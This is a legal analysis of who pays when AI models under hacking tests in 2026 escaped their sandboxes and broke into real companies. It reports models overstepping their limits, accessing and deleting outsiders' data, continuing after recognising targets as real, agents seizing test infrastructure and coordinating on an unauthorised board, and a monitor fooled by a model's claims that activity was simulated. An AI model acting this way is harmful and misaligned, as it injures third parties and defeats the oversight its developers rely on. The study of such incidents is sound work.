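Irregular could reply that the committees wrote about "developers and deployers", and that a firm evaluating a model for its developer is neither. SB 53, another California law from the same year, gives this argument some support because its definition of deployment excludes access for evaluation. But SB 53 also weakens the argument, because legislators could have written a similar exemption into AB 316, and they chose "used" rather than "deployed".

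Whether AB 316 covers a tester probably matters less than it seems. A tester it does not cover could argue that Claude acted autonomously, but a court would probably reject that argument for the reasons the Canadian tribunal gave. A covered tester could still blame the lab's instructions. A supplier of hosting or package software has a better case that it did not use the AI, and it would hardly need the autonomy argument because it could say that the model was someone else's.

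### SB 53 and the incident nobody had to report

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with transparency rather than compensation. It covers "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly's privacy committee, in its analysis, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

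Under the statute, which is reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
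- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face attack resembled both, but nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion. The statute counts intangible property, so lost data could in principle count toward that total.

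In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED said that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is accurate for three of the law's four categories of incident. The second is overstated. The exclusion appears only in the category about deception and applies only to tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

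The fourth category is therefore the only one that might have covered the attack. The models subverted a control, but it is doubtful that they used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", because exploiting a software flaw is closer to picking a lock than to lying to the owner. A regulator would also need to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI has the stronger argument, though the matter is less clear than KQED suggested. Claude's intrusions during Irregular's tests more clearly fall outside the law, since the model defeated no control and Anthropic has not reported that Claude deceived anyone.

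An escape that disables a hospital and kills a patient is reportable, but one that only copies a company's files probably is not. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is not finished.

Other parts of SB 53 do apply during testing. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. But giving a model to an outside tester does not count as deployment, so the developer does not have to publish the report required for a release.

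These rules give a victim little direct help. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The developer has no duty under SB 53 to notify an organisation that was hacked by its model, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. An outside tester that has not trained a frontier model has no reporting duty, although it may report an incident as a member of the public. The published framework may be the most useful part for a plaintiff, who could compare what the developer promised with what it did.

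### The new European Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classes software as a product, and its recitals name AI systems. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December in the original text. Because the product's launch date determines which rules apply, a directive from 1985 still governs a model launched in November 2026, even if it injures someone in 2028. The new rules therefore cannot apply to the intrusions of spring and summer 2026.

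Only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, can suffer compensable damage under the directive. They can claim for three kinds:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

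The European Union's recitals distinguish destroying data from leaking it and state that pure economic loss and invasions of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. These limits exclude most of the harm that the 2026 intrusions are known to have caused.

A person who qualifies has considerable advantages. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. When several companies are liable, each can owe the whole loss, and no contract between them can reduce what the victim receives. The manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available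 would not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence.

### Has anyone put a test system on the market?

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it commercially in the Union, even free of charge, for distribution, consumption or use. Putting a product into service means first using it commercially in the Union when it has not already been placed on the market.

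A claimant could argue that a commercial lab puts a model into service when it runs a test inside the Union. The definition of "manufacturer" supports this argument because it includes a company that makes a product for its own use. However, the recitals give lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples of products that go straight into service, and state that a product normally leaves the manufacturer's control at that point. Testing a model inside a sealed network to decide whether it is safe to release is quite different from putting a lift into use for passengers, so a court would probably side with the developer.

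The claimant has a stronger case if the lab sends the model to an independent testing firm in, say, Germany. The lab has then supplied software for another business to use, which counts even if the firm paid nothing. The lab would argue that supplying a model for inspection is not supplying it "on the Union market". The directive has no express exemption for evaluation like the one in SB 53, so the question is more open than it is for an in-house test.

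It is also unclear whether the directive applies when the model under test has already been released, as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, had been. For a later model in the same position, a claimant could argue that the product was already on the market when the test began. The developer would reply that the version with reduced refusals was a different product, which it had never supplied. The directive treats some substantially modified products as new, but only when someone makes them available or puts them into service, so the question would again be whether the test counted as either.

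### A hacked company and a hacked private person

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer in Dublin is testing an unreleased model when it gets onto the internet and breaks into a web-hosting company in Lyon. The model deletes the company's customer database and the family photographs that a retired teacher kept on the company's servers. The company spends €80,000 on repairs and loses €40,000 in sales. The teacher pays a specialist €900 to recover her photographs.

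The company cannot claim its €120,000 under the directive, even if the model was defective, because it is not a natural person. The teacher is a natural person and her loss is of a kind the directive covers, but small changes in the facts would alter her position. The table assumes for now that the model counts as a defective product on the market.

| What happens | Company | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
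| The model deletes files, and recovery costs money | No claim | Can claim the cost |
| The model deletes files, and a free backup exists | No claim | Probably no loss to claim |
| The model copies files without damaging them | No claim | No claim, though data protection law may help |
| The model deletes photographs that the owner also sells professionally | No claim | No claim, because even partly professional data is excluded |
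| The model ruins a laptop used for both work and family | No claim | Can claim for the laptop |

If the company compensates the teacher first, national law may let it take over her claim and recover the €900 from the developer. The company would still bear its own €120,000 loss unless it could sue on another ground.

The assumption about the market matters here because the teacher, too, would recover nothing under the directive if the developer proved that it had neither launched the model nor put it into service. She could recover her €900 if the developer had launched the same model in January 2027 and a defect had caused the same deletion while a customer was using it. Both victims could still sue under national fault rules, which the directive leaves in place. French law is fairly open to claims for purely financial loss, whereas German negligence law mainly protects listed rights such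 as health and property.

### The AI Act's exclusion for testing

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) regulates how companies develop and supply AI. It does not itself give victims a right to damages, but if a company breaks a mandatory safety rule, a court may presume under the Product Liability Directive that the product was defective.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, notes that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models before providers place them on the market or put them into service. Under recital 25, the exclusion covers product-oriented testing as well as pure science. On its face, it covers a hacking test of an unreleased model.

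The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment. After a misconfigured test, a claimant would emphasise that the system had a live connection. The developer would reply that it had planned a simulation, and could add that breaking into a practice network is not the model's intended purpose. A test that deliberately grants internet access is closer to real-world testing under this definition.

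*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes a similar difficulty in medicine, where a hospital might run a diagnostic system on live patient data without showing anyone the results. It argues that this could count as real-world testing, while purely technical checks might not. It also warns that developers could exploit the unclear boundary by adding live data to a simulated environment.

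Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, also distinguishes testing a model from using it inside the company. He argues, while acknowledging that the question is open, that the Act applies once a provider makes a system available for its own use in the Union, unless it developed and deployed that system solely for scientific research and development. On his reading, a lab that evaluates a model's hacking ability before any internal use would fall outside the Act. A lab whose staff already use the model to write software would probably fall inside it, and a break-in during that work would be harder to describe as a testing accident.

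### Incident duties for the largest models

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, have additional duties under Article 55. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Pistillo explains that the duties to assess and mitigate apply throughout a covered model's lifecycle, including development before release. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion in Article 2(8), which a provider could rely on for a model it has never released. The argument is weaker for a model already on the European market.

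The Act defines a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical one, and it has no $1 billion threshold. Its definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. The theft of limited datasets might still fall short of serious harm to property, although the fundamental rights duties could apply if the datasets contained personal data.

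The voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers show that they comply, is more specific about hacking. Providers that follow it send the AI Office an initial report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta declined. The report creates a dated record of what the provider knew, which a victim might later ask a court to order the provider to disclose, though reporting does not itself compensate anyone.

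### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

The European Commission had proposed a separate law for fault-based claims in September 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have let courts obtain evidence from AI providers and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it would have helped companies as well as individuals.

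The presumption might have helped the hacked company in Lyon. If the company had proved that the developer broke a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that this fault caused the model's harmful behaviour. The power to order disclosure would have been less useful, because it covered only systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a hacking test does not obviously fall into any of those classes. The proposal also would not have changed which losses national law compensates.

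In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation, but that the proposal was already in difficulty. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025. A European company hacked by an AI system under test therefore has to prove fault and causation under the ordinary rules of whichever national law applies.

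## Misconfigured outside tests, April to July 2026: the lab and its contractor

Fault is harder to prove when two companies shared the work. Irregular, the security-testing firm behind the Claude intrusion described at the start, ran hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in an environment that should have had no internet connection. It had one, and models from all four labs got into outsiders' systems. A victim could sue the tester, the lab or both, on different legal grounds.

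### How the intrusions came to light

The connection stayed open for roughly six months before anyone noticed. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found six harmful runs, which it groups into three incidents. Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them, and published its findings on 30 July.

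Irregular then told its other clients. It informed OpenAI on 29 July and Google in late July, and it also told Meta about Meta's own case, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the company found a fourth incident that dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reports finding no other case as serious. The table's dates for when Meta's case and Anthropic's fourth incident became public come from Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), an article hostile to Irregular.

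| Lab | Intrusions | How the lab found out | Notice to victims | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Its own review, 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Its own review, August | After discovery | 9 September |
| OpenAI | Date unclear | From Irregular, 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Date unclear | From Irregular | Date unclear | 6 August |
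| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | Date unclear | 18 September |

The delay between an intrusion and the notice could support a separate claim, because a company cannot change stolen passwords until it knows about the theft. Under section 321 of the Restatement (Second), someone who realises, or should realise, that an earlier act has endangered others must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Anthropic gave notice three days after discovering the intrusions, which looks reasonable. A victim would argue that Anthropic should have realised the danger much earlier, since it already held the transcripts.

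### What the models did to outsiders

The company that shared a name with Irregular's invented target suffered more damage than Anthropic first reported. In the most aggressive of the four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user account, according to Anthropic's September assessment. The deletion may help the company legally, because destroying data is closer to property damage than copying it is.

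In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI and used credentials from one of the machines that ran the package to enter a security company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for the target elsewhere. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into a real company, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

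In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that another machine was already using. It then found a password on an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's private information.

OpenAI's case resembles the first of Anthropic's. The invented target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website through a basic vulnerability, then found and used credentials for operating the site. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

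Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it guessed a password at one company, which shared a name with the fictional target, and used credentials found in public online repositories at the other two. Google maintains that the model stopped each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google also said that the companies suffered no harm (TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*). If that is literally true, the companies have no negligence claim. But a company that had to pay investigators and reset its passwords has lost money even if the intruder took nothing.

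Meta has said the least. It denied that its model had escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack, and promised a full report.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular attributes all of these cases to one fault. A spokesperson called the first three labs' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026)). When Google's case became public in September, the firm said it was the same issue (TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). Irregular's long post in August did not give the total number of intrusions. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of making several compromises sound like a single incident (The Blaze's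 *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026)).

Although one mistake is easier to excuse than several, the explanation that a single fault was to blame may not help Irregular much in court, because the fault persisted through tests for four clients and the firm learned of it only from a client.

At a Bloomberg event in London, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said that the "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended", and that the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, according to Bloomberg. A claimant could use these remarks against the firm, because courts generally admit statements by a defendant's own chief executive. Rule 407 would probably bar the use of the repair to prove carelessness, but it does not ordinarily bar an explanation of what went wrong. If the controls were that easy to set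 up, the burden B in Learned Hand's inequality was very small.

Lahav's account also affects how much blame Anthropic shares. In July Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which suggests that both made mistakes. Lahav also called it a misunderstanding but traced it to an error in setting up the controls. The other labs' cases support his version, since four clients are unlikely to have misunderstood the same firm independently.

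### The tester's duty to strangers

Irregular probably owed the hacked companies a duty of care, even though it had no contract with them. Anyone whose own activity puts others at risk must ordinarily take reasonable care, and Irregular built and ran the environment from which the models attacked.

Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) offers another route. It applies to anyone who provides a service to a client, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If the provider is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the third party can sue, provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

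- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the provider had taken on a duty that the client owed to the third party
- the client or the third party relied on the provider to do the work

Keeping the model contained during a test of its hacking ability protects outsiders, even though the test itself does not. The reliance condition is probably the easiest to meet. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, presumably because Anthropic thought Irregular had made sure of that. Reliance by Anthropic is enough, so the victims did not need to know that Irregular existed.

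Irregular would cite *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), in which the California Supreme Court applied section 324A narrowly. Dow Chemical had researched the toxicology of silicones for Dow Corning, and women with silicone breast implants later sued Dow Chemical for doing it carelessly. The court held that Dow Chemical owed them no duty, because its limited research was not an undertaking to make the implants safe. Irregular could similarly say that it had undertaken to measure models, not to protect the public. But the women in *Artiglio* sued over a product that another company sold years later, whereas Irregular's test itself did the harm.

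The contracts are not public, so nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Irregular promised to do. Section 324A covers only physical harm to people or things, so a company that lost data and working time faces the same difficulty as it does under the rule on abnormally dangerous activities.

Breach would be easier to prove than duty. Irregular intended to isolate the tests but did not, and it gave at least one invented company a real company's name. Looking up a domain takes seconds, and the internet's standards body has reserved endings such as ".test" and ".invalid" for safe use since 1999. Irregular could reply that realistic names make for better tests, but it could have chosen a realistic name that nobody else was using.

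The design of the exercises may also count against the firm. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that testers sometimes set a model an impossible task and score the techniques it tries. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because models that cannot complete a task often look for a way around it. A firm that sets impossible tasks therefore has a particular reason to check beforehand that the model cannot get out of the test environment.

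### When a lab is liable for its contractor

A client is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. Someone who hires a competent roofer does not have to pay when the roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, because the roofer controls the work and can include the cost of insurance in the price.

Irregular looks like an independent contractor because it has its own staff, its own test environment and several competing clients. Bloomberg reports that its investor Sequoia has praised its practice of "embedding" inside labs, and a claimant could argue from this that the firm worked more like a department of each lab. But close cooperation is weak evidence of that unless the labs could also direct how Irregular's employees did their jobs.

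The general rule has exceptions, but the Restatement (Second) also defines the relevant ones in terms of physical harm. A victim who lost only data would therefore need a court willing to extend them to that loss.

**Careless selection.** A client is liable if it did not take reasonable care to hire a competent contractor. This would be hard to prove for the 2026 tests, because Irregular had been operating since 2023, had already worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and no accident had become public before July. The argument would be stronger in a future case, because OpenAI and Anthropic now know what went wrong and both said they would keep working with the firm (Globes).

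**Retained control.** A client that keeps control of part of the work must use it with reasonable care. A general right to stop the work, inspect it or receive reports is not enough, so access to the logs would not by itself make a lab liable. Anthropic, however, wrote the prompt, decided which safeguards to switch off and supplied the evaluation harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and passes on its commands. It would be responsible for carelessness in those parts, but it has a better defence on the network, which Irregular ran.

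*Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021) shows how a court might separate the lab's liability from its contractor's. Qualcomm had switched off some electrical circuits at its plant and left others live before a contractor inspected the equipment. The contractor removed a panel, and a live circuit badly burned a specialist working on the inspection. The California Supreme Court held that Qualcomm was not liable, because nothing showed that it had failed to disclose the hazard or that its handling of the shutdown had contributed to the injury. The lab could compare itself to Qualcomm, since it gave a tester a system whose dangers the tester understood. The comparison is imperfect because California gives clients special protection against claims by their contractors' workers, and the hacked companies were outsiders.

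Anthropic's reforms could strengthen future claims of this kind. The company now sets detailed rules for how partners isolate and monitor its unreleased models. A lab that approves each network configuration may find it harder to argue that the network was the tester's responsibility, although setting requirements is different from running the work.

**Inherently dangerous work.** In *Bower v Peate* (1876), an English landowner hired a contractor to demolish and rebuild his house. The contractor promised to support the house next door, but the support was inadequate and the neighbour's house was damaged. The court held the landowner liable because someone who orders work that will naturally endanger a neighbour cannot escape responsibility by hiring someone else to take the precautions. American courts apply a similar rule to work that carries a special danger the client knows about.

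This exception is probably the victim's best argument for making a lab pay for Irregular's mistake. The lab had removed safeguards from a model and directed it to hack, and Anthropic itself wrote that such tests are safe only with proper containment. The exception does not cover carelessness unrelated to the special danger, such as a demolition worker's traffic accident on the way to the site. An open connection is related to that danger, because isolation is the main precaution against a hacking model reaching outsiders. The lab would answer that such tests are routine and that very few of them have hurt anyone. Unlike the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, this exception does not require danger to remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, so a court could reject strict liability and still hold the lab responsible for its contractor's negligence.

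### The prompt, the logs and the model that carried on

A lab is liable for its own negligence, whatever its contractor did. Much of the evidence on this point comes from Anthropic, which has published far more than other labs and may look worse than them as a result.

In Claude's tests, Anthropic wrote the prompt around Irregular's scenario, which may be why The Indian Express says Irregular asked the models to hack certain targets. OpenAI has not said who wrote the instructions in its case.

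The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered more for some models than for others. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incidents with edited records. After finding the real company, Opus 4.7 interacted with its site in about 69 per cent of replays, but in none when the researchers added a note from the operator forbidding access. A clear boundary might therefore have protected that victim. A reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. The actual runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given at the start might have had little effect by the end.

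These figures would help Anthropic argue that its omission did not cause the package incident. A claimant would reply that a lab whose model stops following its limits so quickly needs to watch it more closely. Either side's experts could question the experiments, which Anthropic describes as imperfect reconstructions.

The logs are a bigger problem for the company. Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look, which suggests the evidence was fairly easy to find. According to its August post, it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The January run used the same route to the internet that the research model later took. If someone at either company had examined that run in January, they could have closed the connection before April.

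Anthropic could reply that ordinary monitoring might have missed some of the danger. When it tested an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 records, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. With those statements removed, it flagged about half. But both companies could have checked whether a supposedly isolated machine was contacting public internet addresses, without having to judge the model's reasoning.

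One fault in the January incident was the lab's alone. After making its target unreachable, Claude tried to abandon the task, but an error in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. Claude tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with a working way to quit, the model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A working exit command is easy to provide, and its absence may well have caused the January break-in.

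Opus 4.7 continued after identifying a company as real. In negligence, this behaviour is mainly evidence of what Anthropic should have foreseen. Whether a model's apparent knowledge can count as a company's criminal intent is a question for hacking law. In California, AB 316 would stop either company from arguing that the model had acted autonomously. Irregular can still argue that Anthropic trained a model that did not stop, and Lahav has said that the models made the original error worse.

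That argument is harder to make than it appears. Anthropic's research model stopped, as did Gemini by Google's account, but this may not show that a well-trained model would have stopped, because stopping may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which its research model had backed off, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. A claimant would need expert evidence that some feasible form of training would have produced a safer model.

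The timing also makes it hard to divide the damage into an innocent part and a reckless part. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 found the real company at action 1,816 and described it as real at action 1,820. It then downloaded the email addresses and deleted the account.

### Who pays the victim, and who pays in the end

If a court finds both companies at fault for the same loss, it may hold them jointly and severally liable, which lets the victim collect the full recoverable amount from either one, but not twice. If one company is insolvent or can't be reached, the other bears the loss instead of the victim. This matters because Irregular had only a few dozen employees and is based in Israel, while the labs are far larger and easier to sue in the United States.

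California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses. Proposition 51, which voters passed in 1986, made each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic damages, such as pain and emotional distress (Civil Code section 1431.2). A hacked company's repair costs and lost business are economic, so a lab that bore only a small part of the fault could have to pay for all of them. The victim's own fault, such as a weak password, would reduce the total first. Many other states have restricted the rule more heavily, so a victim there might have to pursue Irregular separately for its share.

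The company that pays can then seek money from the other through a claim called contribution. California's contribution statute divides a joint judgment equally, but the courts have developed a separate claim, equitable indemnity, which divides the loss according to fault. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager injured in a motorcycle race sued the organisers, who blamed his parents for poor supervision. The California Supreme Court let the organisers seek a share from the parents but refused to limit the boy's recovery from any one defendant. A lab that paid solely because the work was inherently dangerous could ask Irregular to reimburse it in full, unless their contract said otherwise.

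A settlement can change this division. If Irregular settles with the victim and a California court finds the settlement was in good faith, the lab can no longer seek contribution or equitable indemnity based on fault from Irregular. The lab gets credit for what Irregular paid but could still owe the rest. Courts therefore check whether the settlement roughly matches the settling party's likely share, although they also consider how much that party can afford.

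Several labs' models may have entered the same company's systems. Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. Those instances could have been other runs of Claude, and nothing public shows that OpenAI's or Google's models attacked the same target. If they did, the victim might be unable to prove which model caused which damage. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. A hacked company that sued every lab involved could ask a court to put the same burden on the labs.

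### The case for putting most of the loss on Irregular

Irregular sold expertise in running dangerous tests, and isolation was the most basic part of the job. All four labs had trouble in its environment, although they had different models and presumably different procedures. The firm chose a target name that belonged to someone else, failed to detect the traffic, and fixed the fault less than a day after learning of it. A lab that hires a specialist should be able to rely on it, and if courts made clients repeat every check, outside testing would become slower and more expensive. The labs could add that Irregular was best placed to notice a pattern, because only it saw tests for all four.

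Anthropic's false statement to Claude about internet access also looks less careless from this perspective, because the company was passing on what it believed about the contractor's network. The statement may have made Claude more willing to treat real systems as simulated, but it would have been true if Irregular had configured the environment correctly.

### The case for putting most of the loss on the lab

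The lab created the unusual danger. It trained the model, knew more about its tendencies than any contractor could, and removed the protections that would normally have blocked the attacks. It also profits from the finished model, while the contractor earns a fee. If the lab set a tight deadline for the tests, it contributed to the time pressure that Lahav blames.

The lab could also have caught the mistake easily. Testing the connection once before the first run would have protected every later victim, and Anthropic had the transcripts that showed the problem. It has admitted to relying largely on a single layer of defence. A company with the money to train a frontier model can afford a second layer, and making it pay for the harm gives it a reason to inspect its contractors. If most of the loss fell on a small firm that could not pay for a serious accident, the threat of liability would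 do little to prevent one.

For the incidents from April on, a court would have good reason to assign the larger share of fault to Irregular, because its open connection made them all possible and Anthropic had a plausible reason to trust it. Anthropic's share should still be substantial, since it had a separate opportunity to stop the harm and missed it for months. For the January incident, a court could assign the larger share to Anthropic because of the broken exit command. OpenAI, Meta and Google have published too little about their prompts and monitoring for a similar estimate, and a victim would need their records to establish their share.

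## The OpenAI escape of May to July 2026: was the developer negligent?

OpenAI has no outside tester to share the blame for the attack on Hugging Face. It built the models, chose the benchmark, ran the network and decided when to continue. But it had put up a barrier, so a claimant cannot simply point to an open connection, as Irregular's victims can. The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong from 5 July, when staff found that agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) had taken over part of the test environment. Hugging Face would probably have more trouble recovering damages for the kind of loss it suffered than proving carelessness.

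### The sequence, and who vouches for it

Most of the public evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many events to the minute. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds an outside account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse about 1,300 transcripts.

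They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or check the claims in its report. As a result, almost all the evidence about what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI. A negligence claim would depend on that evidence, and a claimant would need a court to order the company to hand over more.

The agents escaped by exploiting flaws in a software-package service that OpenAI hosted for its test environment. The dates in the table come from OpenAI.

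| Date (2026) | Event | Where other accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity | |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the package service | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover the takeover and take the service offline | |
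| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | METR gives both 7 and 8 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | METR has the attack winding down on 12 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads staff to the link with Hugging Face | California alleges that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face |

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, gives the same dates for the events of May to early July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But it took much of its account from the two August reports, so it does not independently confirm those dates.

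The length of the attack is also uncertain. OpenAI's timed entries run from 04:38 on 11 July to 00:54 on 13 July, about 44 hours, and it lists further activity on 13 July without a time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted "roughly two-and-a-half days". METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

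The disagreement about discovery matters more, because it bears on how well OpenAI was watching. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI reports that its own tool raised an alert on 19 July, and that the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The versions partly overlap, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and its answers on 20 July helped OpenAI make the connection. In either version, OpenAI did not stop the tests until six days after the attack had ended.

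### The duty to strangers

California Civil Code section 1714 makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Under *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), courts exempt a type of conduct from this rule only when public policy clearly supports an exemption, after weighing factors such as foreseeability, the burden on defendants and the availability of insurance.

OpenAI might argue that it should be exempt because liability would discourage safety tests. I doubt a court would agree, because Hugging Face had no say in the test and no reason to know about it. The danger came from OpenAI's own test. The argument would be different if OpenAI had only failed to stop someone else's hackers, because the law seldom requires anyone to protect strangers from dangers that others created.

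That establishes a duty to avoid physical harm to people and property. It may not extend to purely financial loss.

### Which precautions were worth their cost?

Learned Hand's inequality is easiest to use when the claimant names a particular precaution. It then becomes:

B < ΔP × L

B and L are still the burden and the loss, and ΔP is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of harm. L is based on the losses a careful company would have foreseen, so OpenAI could not limit it to what Hugging Face actually lost. California juries hear a simpler instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, but lawyers could use this formula to argue the case.

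Suppose, using invented figures, that two more weeks of work on the test environment would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that an attack on an outsider would cause $20 million in losses. The delay would have been worth it if it reduced the probability of an attack by more than 5 percentage points. In early May, OpenAI could plausibly have estimated the total probability of an attack at less than 5%. By 5 July, agents had reached the internet and seized control of a service inside the test environment, so such a low estimate would be hard to defend.

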